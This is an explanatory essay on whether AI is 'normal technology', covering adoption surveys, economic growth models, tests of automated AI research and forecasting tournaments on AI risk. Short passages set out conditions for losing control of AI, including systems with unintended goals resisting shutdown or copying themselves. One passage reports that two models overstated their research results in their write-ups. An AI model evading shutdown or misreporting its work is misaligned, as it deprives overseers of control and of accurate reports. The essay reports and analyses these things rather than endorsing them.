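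Electrification is the main precedent. At first, many factory owners replaced a steam engine with an electric motor but kept the shafts and belts that carried power to every machine. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work. This took decades because it required new buildings, skills and ways of managing.

*AI is not normal technology* accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first, but objects that this would not show that AI is like earlier technologies, since an AI system might help people redesign a factory and an electric motor could not. In September 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor restated their position in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They explained that they were proposing to treat AI like other powerful general-purpose technologies, not classifying technologies as normal or abnormal. Their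 reason was that many of the limits on AI's power lie outside the technology itself. Air traffic control, for example, still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the obvious drawbacks of not modernising it.

### How fast AI is spreading

The most detailed reply is *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by Scott Alexander and others from the team behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI rapidly becomes superintelligent. They dispute the normal technology view on diffusion, speed limits and superintelligence, and expect AI to start improving itself in a feedback loop within two to ten years.

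On diffusion, Narayanan and Kapoor pointed to about 50 uses of software that predicts what individuals will do, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most still rely on simple statistical methods that are decades old. Caution seems justified, since one widely used tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, did well in its developer's tests but then missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

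Alexander and colleagues answer that this describes only the most cautious users, while the boldest determine how fast a technology spreads. A hospital needs meetings, contracts and training before it installs a sepsis tool, but a doctor can open ChatGPT without asking anyone. They cite one study in which 76% of doctors used it for clinical decisions and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

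Narayanan and Kapoor reply that having access to a technology, or trying it, is not the same as diffusion, which depends on how much people use it and what for. Most doctors in an American Medical Association survey used AI, but that included transcribing dictated notes. The share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024. Narayanan and Kapoor also don't count how quickly ChatGPT gained its first 100 million users as evidence of diffusion. The app Threads grew at least as fast and then became "something of a dud", and ChatGPT seems to have taken about another year to reach 200 million.

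The doctors' figures of 76% and 12% differ so much partly because the surveys counted different things, so neither settles how deeply medicine relies on AI. The more important objection is about who needs to adopt AI. Alexander and colleagues are mainly concerned with adoption by AI companies, governments and armed forces. An AI company can use its newest model for its own research without waiting for hospitals or factories to change. If that research made AI vastly more capable, slow adoption elsewhere might no longer protect people from sudden effects.

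Narayanan and Kapoor don't think self-improvement would lead to superintelligence, because better technical design can't overcome the external obstacles to building and deploying powerful systems. But they concede that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves self-improvement. This concession is important because their view is meant to hold however fast AI improves.

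### Speed limits on learning

Self-driving cars are the normal technology view's best example of a limit on how fast AI can develop. DeepMind's AlphaZero program played chess against itself and became better than any human within hours. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because engineers could not let them practise freely on public roads. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar limits in medicine and economic policy, where learning something new may require experiments on people.

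Alexander and colleagues point out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, some after only ten or twenty hours at the wheel. They argue that self-driving cars took decades because AI needs far more practice than a person does. If future AI learns as much from each example as a human does, or more, the delay will be shorter.

This answer is strong for driving but weaker for medicine. A better learner might need fewer patients in a drug trial, or choose better drugs to test, but if doctors need to know how patients are doing after five years, the trial still takes five years. The overall effect depends on how much progress has to wait for such experiments, which neither side estimates.

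Narayanan and Kapoor expect the automation of AI research to increase gradually, with no single moment when self-improvement begins. Alexander and colleagues agree that there will be no sudden jump, but argue that a gradual process can still be very fast. They compare it to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but steep.

### What superintelligence would mean

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that intelligence can be measured on a single scale. They think it is more useful to ask how much power a technology gives people to change the world, and people with good tools have far more power than people without them. They argue that AI can "blow past" humans in a narrow game such as chess but in few real tasks, because much of the world is unpredictable for anyone. As tests of this view, they predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained humans at forecasting geopolitical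 events or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

Alexander and colleagues cite a paper that jokingly uses the same reasoning to show that no machine can be larger than a human. Size also has several dimensions, and nobody can say whether a long, thin snake is bigger than a person, but a jumbo jet clearly is. Similarly, it may be impossible to say whether Mozart was cleverer than Einstein, but both were cleverer than a tree shrew. Alexander and colleagues also see no reason why the limit of what is possible should be close to what humans can do. Forecasting has improved repeatedly since the 1980s, first when researchers identified superforecasters and later when they found better ways to combine forecasts.

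Narayanan and Kapoor say this misses their point. They don't think human ability is fixed by biology, and they expect people to get better at forecasting by using AI. But AI systems already outperform humans at such forecasts, so the first of their predictions looks wrong, at least for people working without AI. (Earlier modest forecasts have also had mixed results.) But better forecasts don't automatically give anyone more power over events, and Narayanan and Kapoor think power is what matters.

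Their view is hard to test in other ways because it comes with few dates. Asked what the world would look like in 2027, they answered that it would be much like 2025, but they decline to describe 2035 or 2045. They call their thesis "almost tautological" to readers who share its assumptions. A claim that AI's effects will take decades needs some account of what would count as too fast, and they are now developing a set of AI tests that could serve as an early warning. (Whether governments may set speculative risks aside in the meantime is a separate dispute.)

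### Adoption in 2026

Data from 2026 show AI spreading quickly among firms but having little reported effect so far. In September 2023, 3.7% of American businesses told the Census Bureau that they had used AI in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services. By late 2025 the figure was about 10%, according to *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026). The bureau then began asking about AI use in any business function, which raised the figure to about 18%. The older and newer figures are therefore not comparable. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* reports that the share under the new wording rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026.

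Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, calculates that AI use among firms with at least 250 employees rose from around 30% in February to 40.7% in October. Use is lower among firms with one to four employees, at 23.3%. Acemoglu noted in 2024 that fewer than 1.5% of American businesses had invested in AI in 2019, and thought this unlikely to change quickly because small and medium-sized firms do so much of the relevant work. Using a chatbot takes much less commitment than investing in AI, but small firms have started using AI faster than one would expect from his argument.

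Health care is a useful test of the claim that safety concerns slow AI adoption. According to Kent Applied, the share of health and social care businesses using AI rose from 18.1% to 27.6% between November 2025 and early October 2026, and is now above the national average. But the survey counts a clinic as using AI even if it does so only for billing, so the rise is consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between routine and risky uses.

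In the Census Bureau's survey from November 2025 to February 2026, 95.7% of firms said that AI had not changed their total employment in the previous six months, as Tabarrok reports. Another 2.3% reported an increase and 2.0% a decrease. The answers were almost the same two years earlier, when far fewer firms used AI.

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. It found that 69% of firms were using AI, but the executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity over the past three years. The normal technology view predicts this combination of wide use and little effect at this stage.

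The same executives expect AI to raise productivity at their firms by an average of 1.4% over the next three years. Acemoglu's estimates for GDP, which are the fairer comparison because they include extra investment, range from about 0.9% to 1.6% over ten years. If the executives are right, most or all of the gain he expects in a decade will come in three years. Their forecast is still less than half a percentage point a year, close to the bottom of the OECD economists' range for the United States.

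National statistics may already show signs of a productivity gain from AI. The economist Alex Imas had found no effect of AI there, but in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* he explains that he changed his view in March 2026 after a large upward revision to the data. Productivity can rise for many reasons, so this is weaker evidence than a measured effect within firms would be.

These surveys are a better test of Acemoglu's calculation than of the case against the normal technology view. Alexander and colleagues, who make that case, expect the decisive changes to begin inside a few AI companies, where a survey of American businesses would barely detect them.

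## The case for radical effects

Acemoglu's calculation leaves out faster science, and Baumol's argument works only while some valuable work remains that machines can't do. People who expect radical effects think AI will speed up science and eventually do nearly all work. Their argument runs:

1. AI comes to do most work, including research.
2. Firms can copy AI workers, so the supply of labour grows with investment instead of with the birth rate.
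3. More research labour produces more ideas.
4. Ideas do not get harder to find fast enough to cancel this out.
5. Physical and institutional limits do not stop the process first.

If all of this is true, new ideas lead to more and better AI workers, who produce further ideas, and growth keeps accelerating until it reaches a limit.

Copying AI labour would have a large effect on output, even if nobody had a new idea. Today, a country that doubles its stock of machines gets less than twice the output, because it has the same number of people to work with them. If the machines could also do the people's jobs, doubling the machines would double output, and the country could spend the extra output on more machines. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, call this the main lesson of the research on explosive growth. In a range of standard economic models, growth explodes because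 AI labour is much easier to accumulate than human labour.

### How research produces growth

Semi-endogenous growth theory is a standard account of how research drives long-run growth. It describes the production of ideas with one equation:

$$\dot{A} = c\,R^{\lambda}A^{\phi}$$

- $A$ is the stock of ideas, and $\dot{A}$ is the amount added to it each year.
- $R$ is research effort, such as the number of researchers.
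- $\lambda$ (lambda) is the payoff to extra researchers. If it is 1, twice as many researchers find twice as many ideas. If it is lower, they partly duplicate one another's work.
- $\phi$ (phi) is the effect of past ideas on the search for new ones. If it is positive, earlier discoveries help. If it is negative, the easy discoveries have gone and the rest are harder.
- $c$ is a constant that sets the scale.

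Dividing both sides by $A$ gives the growth rate of ideas, $cR^{\lambda}/A^{1-\phi}$. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, take $\lambda = 1$ and $\phi = -2$ from earlier research. With those values, each time the stock of ideas doubles, it takes eight times as much research to keep it growing at the same rate. If research effort rises by 3% a year, the stock of ideas grows by only 1% a year. As long as people do the research, growth therefore depends in the end on how fast the number of researchers can rise.

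AI could change this because new ideas could then increase the number of researchers. Suppose an AI company has a fixed number of chips, and $A$ is the efficiency of its software. Each time $A$ doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so $R$ doubles too. Suppose also that $\lambda = 1$ and that the first doubling takes a year.

| Doubling of $A$ | Time if $\phi = 0.5$ | Time if $\phi = -2$ |
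|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 1 year |
| Second | 8.5 months | 4 years |
| Third | 6 months | 16 years |
| Fourth | 4.2 months | 64 years |

When $\phi$ is 0.5, keeping up the pace after a doubling takes about 1.4 times as much research, but the company has twice as much, so progress speeds up. The equation gives infinitely many doublings within 41 months, so some limit outside the equation has to end the process. When $\phi$ is −2, keeping up the pace takes eight times as much research, but the company has only twice as much, so progress dwindles.

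In this example, progress accelerates if $\lambda$ is greater than $1-\phi$. A value of −2 doesn't rule out an explosion in the wider economy, though, because an idea there can increase research effort by much more than it adds to the stock of ideas. In the slower of Jones and Tonetti's two main simulations, doubling the stock of ideas makes machines about 17 times as productive. The result depends on whether the extra research that new ideas make possible outweighs the extra difficulty of finding the next ones. Epoch AI's researchers acknowledge in *GATE* (2025), the technical paper on their growth model, that there is very little evidence on this for AI.

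### Where the 18% comes from

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) divides all human work into small tasks and ranks them by the computing power a machine would need to do them. As computing power grows, machines take over harder tasks. The outcome depends mostly on whether there is a hardest task.

If there is no limit to how hard tasks can be, people always have some work left. When machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year, the economy grows by about 2% a year, as rich countries' economies have for a century. But the human brain has finite computing power, so there may be a hardest task. If machines reach it within 20 years, growth rises to 18% a year.

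The 18% growth rate follows from four assumed numbers. Once machines do everything, a unit of machinery produces 0.5 units of output a year. Subtracting 0.1 for wear and 0.04 for people's preference for having things now leaves 0.36. Dividing that by 2, a measure of how reluctant people are to postpone consumption, gives 0.18, or 18%. If a unit of machinery produced only 0.3 units a year, the same calculation would give growth of 8%.

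These numbers also imply that people invest 56% of everything the economy produces. If they invested 20%, the share that Jones and Tonetti assume, new machines would only replace worn-out ones and the economy wouldn't grow. People might well invest far more than 20% if machines were so profitable, but the 18% growth rate still depends partly on how much they are assumed to save.

That scenario leaves out research. When Korinek and Suh add it, growth can become explosive before machines do every task. If $\phi$ is −2, for example, growth explodes in their model when machines do more than 75% of tasks in both production and research. To keep the mathematics manageable, however, they assume here that plenty of one task can make up for a shortage of another. This assumption makes an explosion much easier, and their main scenarios do not include it.

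### Why Epoch AI's model grows so fast

In the GATE model, investment buys chips and pays for research into better chips and software. The extra computing power lets AI do more kinds of tasks and supply more "digital workers" for each kind. Output rises, and part of it goes into further investment. Like Korinek and Suh's main scenarios, GATE holds other technology constant, so its very high growth does not come from AI making discoveries in medicine or materials.

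Potlogea and Ho were surprised by how little automation the model needed for rapid growth. Growth could pass 20% a year when AI could do only 30% of tasks, and 30% a year when it could do between 50% and 70%. A rough calculation with the model's formula suggests why. If AI provides unlimited labour for 30% of tasks, and the people who did them move to the other 70%, the economy's effective supply of labour rises to about 2.5 times its original level. This one-time gain amounts to about 20% a year if spread over five years, but only 3% a year over 30 years, so high growth depends heavily on automation happening quickly.

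Some of GATE's results are plainly wrong. Its standard settings give growth of 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho call extremely unlikely. They also imply the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, 50 times the entire budget of Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project. Potlogea and Ho added more obstacles, including cautious investors and workers who can't change jobs. Growth was still 12% a year when AI could do 40% of tasks, and it became explosive near full automation.

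They conclude that confident sceptics are hard to understand, though they also reject near-certainty that growth will explode. Their result survives several objections, but the tests don't show that the model is close to reality. Even with the obstacles included, the model puts investment in AI far above its actual level, and Potlogea and Ho can't fully explain the difference. The model also assumes that every task eventually becomes automatable, and that software can replace people in physical work without robots. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), the post that announced the model, advises readers to treat the results as qualitative, not as precise predictions. Ege Erdil, the lead author, does not personally forecast the 30% figure. In the comment that Cunningham quotes, he expects such growth to take longer and points to uncertainty about the model itself.

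### Weak links

Jones and Tonetti's model allows AI to improve both production and research, yet it can produce much slower growth. The main reason is the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. In the town that wanted equal numbers of reports and care visits, σ was zero. Acemoglu assumed 0.5. Whenever σ is below 1, the scarcest tasks, which Jones and Tonetti call "weak links", limit total output however cheap the others become.

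Jones and Tonetti calculate how much output would rise if AI became infinitely productive at office and other mental work that makes up a third of the economy. The increase depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, because the remaining work limits output more when σ is low. Output would rise by 18% if σ is 0.3, the value they prefer, and by 50% if it is 0.5. It would more than triple if σ is 0.75. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the disagreement between economists and AI optimists to how seriously they take such bottlenecks.

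Jones and Tonetti then simulate two futures. In the first, AI continues the pattern seen in American business since 1950, with machines improving at their tasks about 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people improve at theirs. Economic growth per person rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. In the second, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, where the gap was 9.5 points a year. Growth passes 6% by 2030, and income becomes infinite in the model before 2060.

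The same equations give both results because they contain a feedback loop. New ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more research. Jones and Tonetti summarise the strength of this loop in a single number. Growth eventually settles at a steady rate if the number is below 1 and explodes if it is above 1. The two simulations give 0.95 and 2.06.

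The slower one is very near the threshold. By Jones and Tonetti's approximation, machines have been taking over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year, and a rate of about 1.75% would be enough for growth to eventually explode. But crossing the threshold would make little difference for decades, and even at 0.95, growth would slowly approach 19% a year. For anyone alive now, the speed of automation matters much more than whether growth eventually explodes.

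Tasks that machines can never do have a similarly delayed effect. If 3% of tasks always need people, growth must eventually fall to the rate at which people improve, which Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5% a year. But in the slower simulation, that future looks the same for 75 years as one in which machines learn to do everything. So ordinary growth over the next few decades would not show that some tasks will always need people.

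| Model | σ | AI improves technology in general | Slow result | Fast result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korinek and Suh | 0.5 | Only in an extension | 2% growth, if people always have tasks left | 18%, if machines can do everything in 20 years |
| GATE | About 0.6 | No | 12% with 40% of tasks automatable and extra obstacles | Over 30% with 50–70% automatable |
| Jones and Tonetti | 0.3 | Yes | 2.5% in 2075 | Infinite income before 2060 |

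Jones and Tonetti base their model on historical evidence more than the other two teams do, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. They asked ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and estimate when machines took them over, a step they call "heroic". If the true pace of automation was half of ChatGPT's estimate, the 3.6-point gap between machines and people could be as small as 0.1 points. The fast simulation also starts with growth of 4.2% a year, about twice the actual rate, so it does not describe the current economy.

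### Limits outside the models

Physical limits would eventually stop explosive growth, but perhaps not soon. Korinek and Suh add a resource in fixed supply, such as minerals, to their model and find that growth ends in stagnation with very low wages. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* similarly objects that economic activity is tightly bound to the use of energy and materials, and that people usually respond to greater efficiency by producing and consuming more. How soon growth would stop depends on how far the economy is from these limits. If energy and materials allowed the world economy to become ten times larger, it could grow at 30% a year for nearly nine years.

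Institutions could limit AI's effects much earlier. Voters may insist on human judges, priests and lawmakers even if machines could do those jobs, and firms may adopt AI slowly for the reasons behind the normal technology view. Korinek and Suh find that holding back automation could keep wages rising when they would otherwise collapse, so workers would have a strong reason to demand such limits. But the economy would lose most of its potential output in the long run.

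People who accept this framework still disagree about the odds. In *The Great Inflection?*, a debate published in Asterisk, one participant gave explosive growth from AI a 65% chance and the other 10–20%. In a conversation published by Epoch AI, a researcher was only 70–80% sure that cheap AI as good as humans at everything would bring growth of 30% a year.

### Growth, intelligence and control

People use this argument to support three different predictions, and each needs premises of its own.

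Explosive growth requires AI to spread through the whole economy. Robots have to build houses and care for patients, or the work that only people can do will limit growth. Governments have to permit this, and somebody has to pay for an enormous number of chips, factories and power stations.

An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI improves AI, sharply accelerating progress. The mathematician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965, and it is central to the *AI 2027* scenario. It could happen inside a few laboratories while the rest of the economy carried on as before, because AI would only have to take over AI research. GATE can't represent this. Potlogea and Ho explain that software in their model could improve that fast only if the whole economy grew by something like 1,000% a year.

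This prediction has demanding premises of its own. If new chips take years to arrive, better software alone has to keep the loop going, as in the example with a fixed number of chips. AI research also depends on experiments, which use the same scarce chips. If experiments account for a fifth of the time a discovery takes, unlimited AI labour for everything else can make research at most five times faster. AI might get round this limit by choosing better experiments or learning more from small ones. Finally, AI that is good at AI research must also become good at other things, or the explosion will matter little outside the laboratory.

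Someone can logically expect one of these outcomes without the other. Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who both worked on forecasts at Epoch AI, expect the economy to eventually double every year or two but think an intelligence explosion is implausible. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Besiroglu described smart AI as only one of many things behind faster growth. Erdil thought AI that could completely replace a remote worker might arrive around 2045.

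For humans to lose control of AI systems, the systems must pursue goals their developers did not intend, and the developers must fail to notice or correct this in time. The systems must also be able to act on those goals and prevent people from stopping them. None of these conditions follows from rapid growth or technical progress. An intelligence explosion would make loss of control more likely if the systems did have unintended goals, because developers would have less time to find out.

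People could also lose control of AI without explosive economic growth. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may bring its dangers sooner, because an economy needs nearly all of its links to improve before it grows much faster, while an attacker needs to break only one. Jones's examples are of human misuse, with a person using AI to hack the financial system or misuse a virology laboratory, but the same reasoning would apply to an AI system that people no longer controlled.

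### Can AI do AI research?

Sarma and colleagues consider the automation of AI research the most relevant early sign of rapid gains in capability. They suggest that planners who assume AGI is far off should reconsider that assumption if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research.

AI has come furthest in programming. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures tasks by how long they take a skilled person and estimates the length of task that AI can complete in half of its attempts. In *Import AI 455*, Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, gives figures of about 30 seconds in 2022, 40 minutes in 2024 and 12 hours by May 2026, which is more than ten doublings in four years. He points out that AI now also writes many of the tests for the code it produces. But programming is only one part of AI research, which Epoch AI has broken down into more than sixty tasks.

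Models have done much worse in tests of complete research projects. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as one that humans had recently developed and the models had not seen. The experiments cost thousands of dollars. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the problem, but they already knew of the human method. This was a single, demanding test, and a model could be useful in research without inventing a method that good.

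In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The agents did all the engineering without human help. The papers' original authors graded the results and rejected both. Kirgis and colleagues explain in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* that most earlier tests used narrow tasks with easily checked answers, which can make AI look closer to replacing researchers than it is. Two papers are a very small sample, though, and the original authors may favour answers that resemble their own.

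Evidence from one leading laboratory is mixed. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*, Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its own AI progress had not sped up significantly, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal measure of capability had risen steadily, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, notes that DeepMind also reported that its new model, Gemini 4 Argon, had not reached either of the company's two warning thresholds for automated AI research.

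Koray Kavukcuoglu, now DeepMind's chief, has since sounded more confident. In an interview published on 29 November, he called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI helping to build its successors, a major factor in the company's recent gains, The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*. An executive's remark is weaker evidence than a measured trend, but both could be true. If ideas are getting harder to find, a laboratory needs ever more research effort to keep progress steady. AI may be supplying that effort, in which case progress would have slowed without it. That would be a large contribution to AI research, but not yet an intelligence explosion.

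AI has gone much further in mathematics. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). Alpöge found it with Anthropic's model, Claude, and guided the approach until, in his words, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The proof is written in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, and Lean's community certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. In October, OpenAI had released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in the theory of computing. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz,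 who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction.

It is no longer reasonable to argue that AI can only recombine what people already know. But mathematics suits AI unusually well. A computer can check every step of a proof, so a system can try a huge number of approaches and easily discard the failures, and the famous problems are already clearly stated. An AI researcher, by contrast, has to decide which question is worth asking, pay for slow experiments and judge whether an ambiguous result means anything. Kirgis and colleagues' agents failed at this kind of work but succeeded at the engineering.

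These parts of research may hold back the rest, and the proofs don't show for how long. Parts of AI research already resemble mathematics, because anyone can measure whether a program runs faster or a model makes fewer errors. AI Frontiers suggests looking for a broader change, in which scientific output begins to rise with spending on computing instead of with the number of researchers. In May 2026 it found no obvious rise in patents per American researcher. That was before the autumn's proofs, and patents would in any case be slow to reflect a change that began in mathematics or inside an AI company.

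## Why evidence and debate have not closed the gap

People who expect modest effects and people who expect radical ones have read much of the same evidence, and some have argued with each other for years. The Forecasting Research Institute has twice tested whether careful debate brings such people closer together, and both times it made little difference.

### Two attempts at agreement

The Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. As Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* describes the plan, superforecasters and specialists would talk to each other, compete for prizes and converge on good estimates of global risks. Asterisk Magazine's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) counts 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. (An account that Hadshar wrote with the Institute has the two numbers the other way round.)

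Nobody can score a forecast about 2100 for decades, so the organisers instead rewarded participants for explaining their reasoning clearly, and shared the arguments among them. They also rewarded participants for correctly predicting the other group's answers, because doing that well should require understanding that group's most persuasive arguments.

One question was how likely the world economy, which now grows by about 3% a year, is to grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100. The median superforecaster said 5% at the start and 2.5% by the end. The median AI expert said 25% both times, so the gap between the two groups grew from fivefold to tenfold.

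These are medians, which can hide people who changed their minds in opposite directions. The AI experts' median also comes from only some of the 80 experts, who worked on various kinds of existential risk, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

Participants had dozens of questions to answer and may not have thought hard enough about this one. The Institute therefore arranged an "adversarial collaboration", in which 22 people who disagreed about AI each spent 20 to 80 hours over two months considering the other side's arguments. They had to summarise the other side's case to that side's satisfaction, but their forecasts still did not converge.

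The main question was how likely AI is to cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, by 2100. The concerned group finished with a median estimate of 20% and the sceptics with 0.12%. Participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change someone's mind about the larger issue. One of the best they found was whether independent evaluators would conclude by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. But the participants' own estimates implied that resolving even a top crux would narrow the gap of about 20 percentage points by only about one point.

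The groups were much closer about the distant future. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years. That question covers more kinds of harm, so the two sets of answers are not directly comparable, but they suggest that part of the disagreement is about when serious harm would happen.

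### Weak arguments and strong starting beliefs

In the Asterisk article, a sceptic about explosive growth who has debated it for years thinks the disagreement persists because the arguments on both sides are weak evidence. Weak evidence shouldn't change people's minds much, so they mostly keep the views they started with.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, shows how this works. It is easiest to use with odds. A probability of 25% is odds of 1 to 3, because the event is expected to happen once for every three times it does not. If $H$ is the radical view and $E$ is a piece of evidence, then

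$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\text{not } H \mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \text{not } H)}$$

The first fraction on the right is a person's prior odds, held before seeing the evidence. The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which measures the strength of the evidence. If the evidence is three times as likely when the radical view is true as when it is false, the ratio is 3, and everyone should triple their odds.

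| | Before | After one such piece of evidence | After four independent pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 2.5% (1 to 39) | 7% (1 to 13) | 68% |
| Median AI expert | 25% (1 to 3) | 50% (1 to 1) | 96% |

After one piece of evidence, the expert and the superforecaster have both moved their estimates in the same direction. The expert's odds are still 13 times the superforecaster's, but the gap between their probabilities has widened from 22.5 to 43 percentage points. An observer could mistake this for stubbornness, although both applied Bayes' rule correctly.

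Enough evidence would still bring their views closer together. After four independent pieces of evidence, both would think the radical view is more likely than not. Ten essays based on the same growth model count as little more than one piece, because they aren't independent.

Asterisk Magazine uses Jones and Tonetti's model as an example of a weak argument. The model can produce either ordinary or explosive growth depending on its assumptions, so for readers who don't already know which assumptions are right, its likelihood ratio is close to 1 and they have little reason to change their expectations.

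According to the article, people's starting beliefs come from "a lifetime of evidence", almost none of it directly about AI. For example, someone who thinks mainly of the past 150 years, when growth in rich countries was fairly steady, will start with a lower probability of explosive growth than someone who thinks of the past ten thousand years, when growth sped up enormously after farming and then industry arrived.

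This explanation is partly circular, as the author admits, because if strength means the power to persuade, an argument that persuades nobody is weak by definition. It also doesn't quite fit the tournament. The superforecasters went from 5% to 2.5%, which roughly halved their odds of explosive growth, as if they had seen evidence against it. If the AI experts had read that evidence the same way, they would have dropped from 25% to about 14%, but they did not move. Unless the superforecasters were responding to something other than the arguments, the two groups also disagreed about what the arguments showed.

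Another person's opinion is evidence, so a superforecaster who learns that the typical AI expert says 25% has some reason to raise their own estimate, even without hearing the expert's argument, unless experts' judgement on this subject is worth very little. Each side can find grounds to discount the other's judgement. Superforecasters earned their reputation on short-range questions, and experts are a self-selected group, since people who expect little from AI are less likely to make a career of it. Results so far don't favour either side. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate overall on the short-range questions.

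### Definitions and questions

Some of the public argument about AI would disappear if everyone used words the same way. According to Sarma and colleagues, changing how a survey question is framed can shift estimates of when AGI will arrive by 10 to 15 years, even if the definition stays the same. But they also report that people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions. Differing definitions can't explain much of the tournament result either, because everyone was asked about the same 15%.

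People also answer different questions without noticing. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) call themselves "extremely bullish on AI" and think an explosion in capabilities is already happening, but they consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and suggest 4–5% as a reasonable baseline. They decline to argue about 2080 or 2100. They could therefore agree with the AI experts in the tournament about this century and still disagree sharply with Dario Amodei, who has said AI could push growth to about 10–15% a year.

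Their position also suggests that people can expect moderate growth without underestimating the technology. These two economists agree with the technologists about what AI will be able to do, but disagree about how it will affect the economy.

### Experience

People who build AI may expect more from it because they have seen more of what it can do. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared 10,980 American adults with 1,334 employees of Anthropic. Anthropic ran and published the study, and has a commercial interest in how people see AI. The economists Charles Jones and Anton Korinek are among the co-authors.

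| | American adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| Think AI could handle four-fifths or more of their present job by 2030 | 5% of workers | Over half |
| Say a task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI | 26% of those who use AI at work | 59% |
| Growth in 2030 implied by the median person's answers | 5.4% | 17.1% |

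The growth figures come from a summary on the Korean PyTorch forum, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026). The researchers calculated them by putting respondents' answers about tasks, adoption and time saved into Anthropic's own economic model; respondents did not forecast growth themselves. When Karger and colleagues asked the American public about growth directly, the median answer for the late 2040s was 2.8%, about half of what the model derives for 2030. Moll and Imas note that the model reaches double-digit growth only in its "extreme" scenario, so the typical employee's answers describe an extreme scenario by the company's own standards.

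The samples also differ. The polling firm Morning Consult surveyed the public through an online panel that people choose to join, and weighted the answers to match the population. The staff survey was an unweighted internal poll. Members of the public could answer "don't know", and the researchers left out those answers, which made up 12–21% of responses depending on the question. Staff could only skip a question. These differences are unlikely to explain a gap as large as 39% versus 91%.

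The public and the staff largely agree about what AI can do now. In both groups, people who expect AI to do more of their own work also expect higher unemployment, and the link is about equally strong. The researchers conclude that the groups differ in their experience of AI's capabilities and don't seem to have different theories of the labour market. Beliefs about how much time AI saves contribute most to the gap in implied growth.

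The survey is good evidence that the groups disagree about capability, but weaker evidence that experience is the reason. People who already expect a great deal from AI are more likely to apply for a job at Anthropic, and working there gives them a financial incentive to keep expecting it. The link with unemployment is also only a correlation. Someone who generally thinks AI is a big deal could give high answers to both questions without having any theory of the labour market.

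In late 2025, Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans and found that 54% of people who use AI at work every day feared job losses from it, compared with 70% of people who don't use it. Daily users would be more afraid than non-users if experience of AI led people to expect more automation, and people who expected automation also expected unemployment. The survey is only a rough test of this, because people who fear AI may avoid it, and fearing an outcome is different from thinking it likely.

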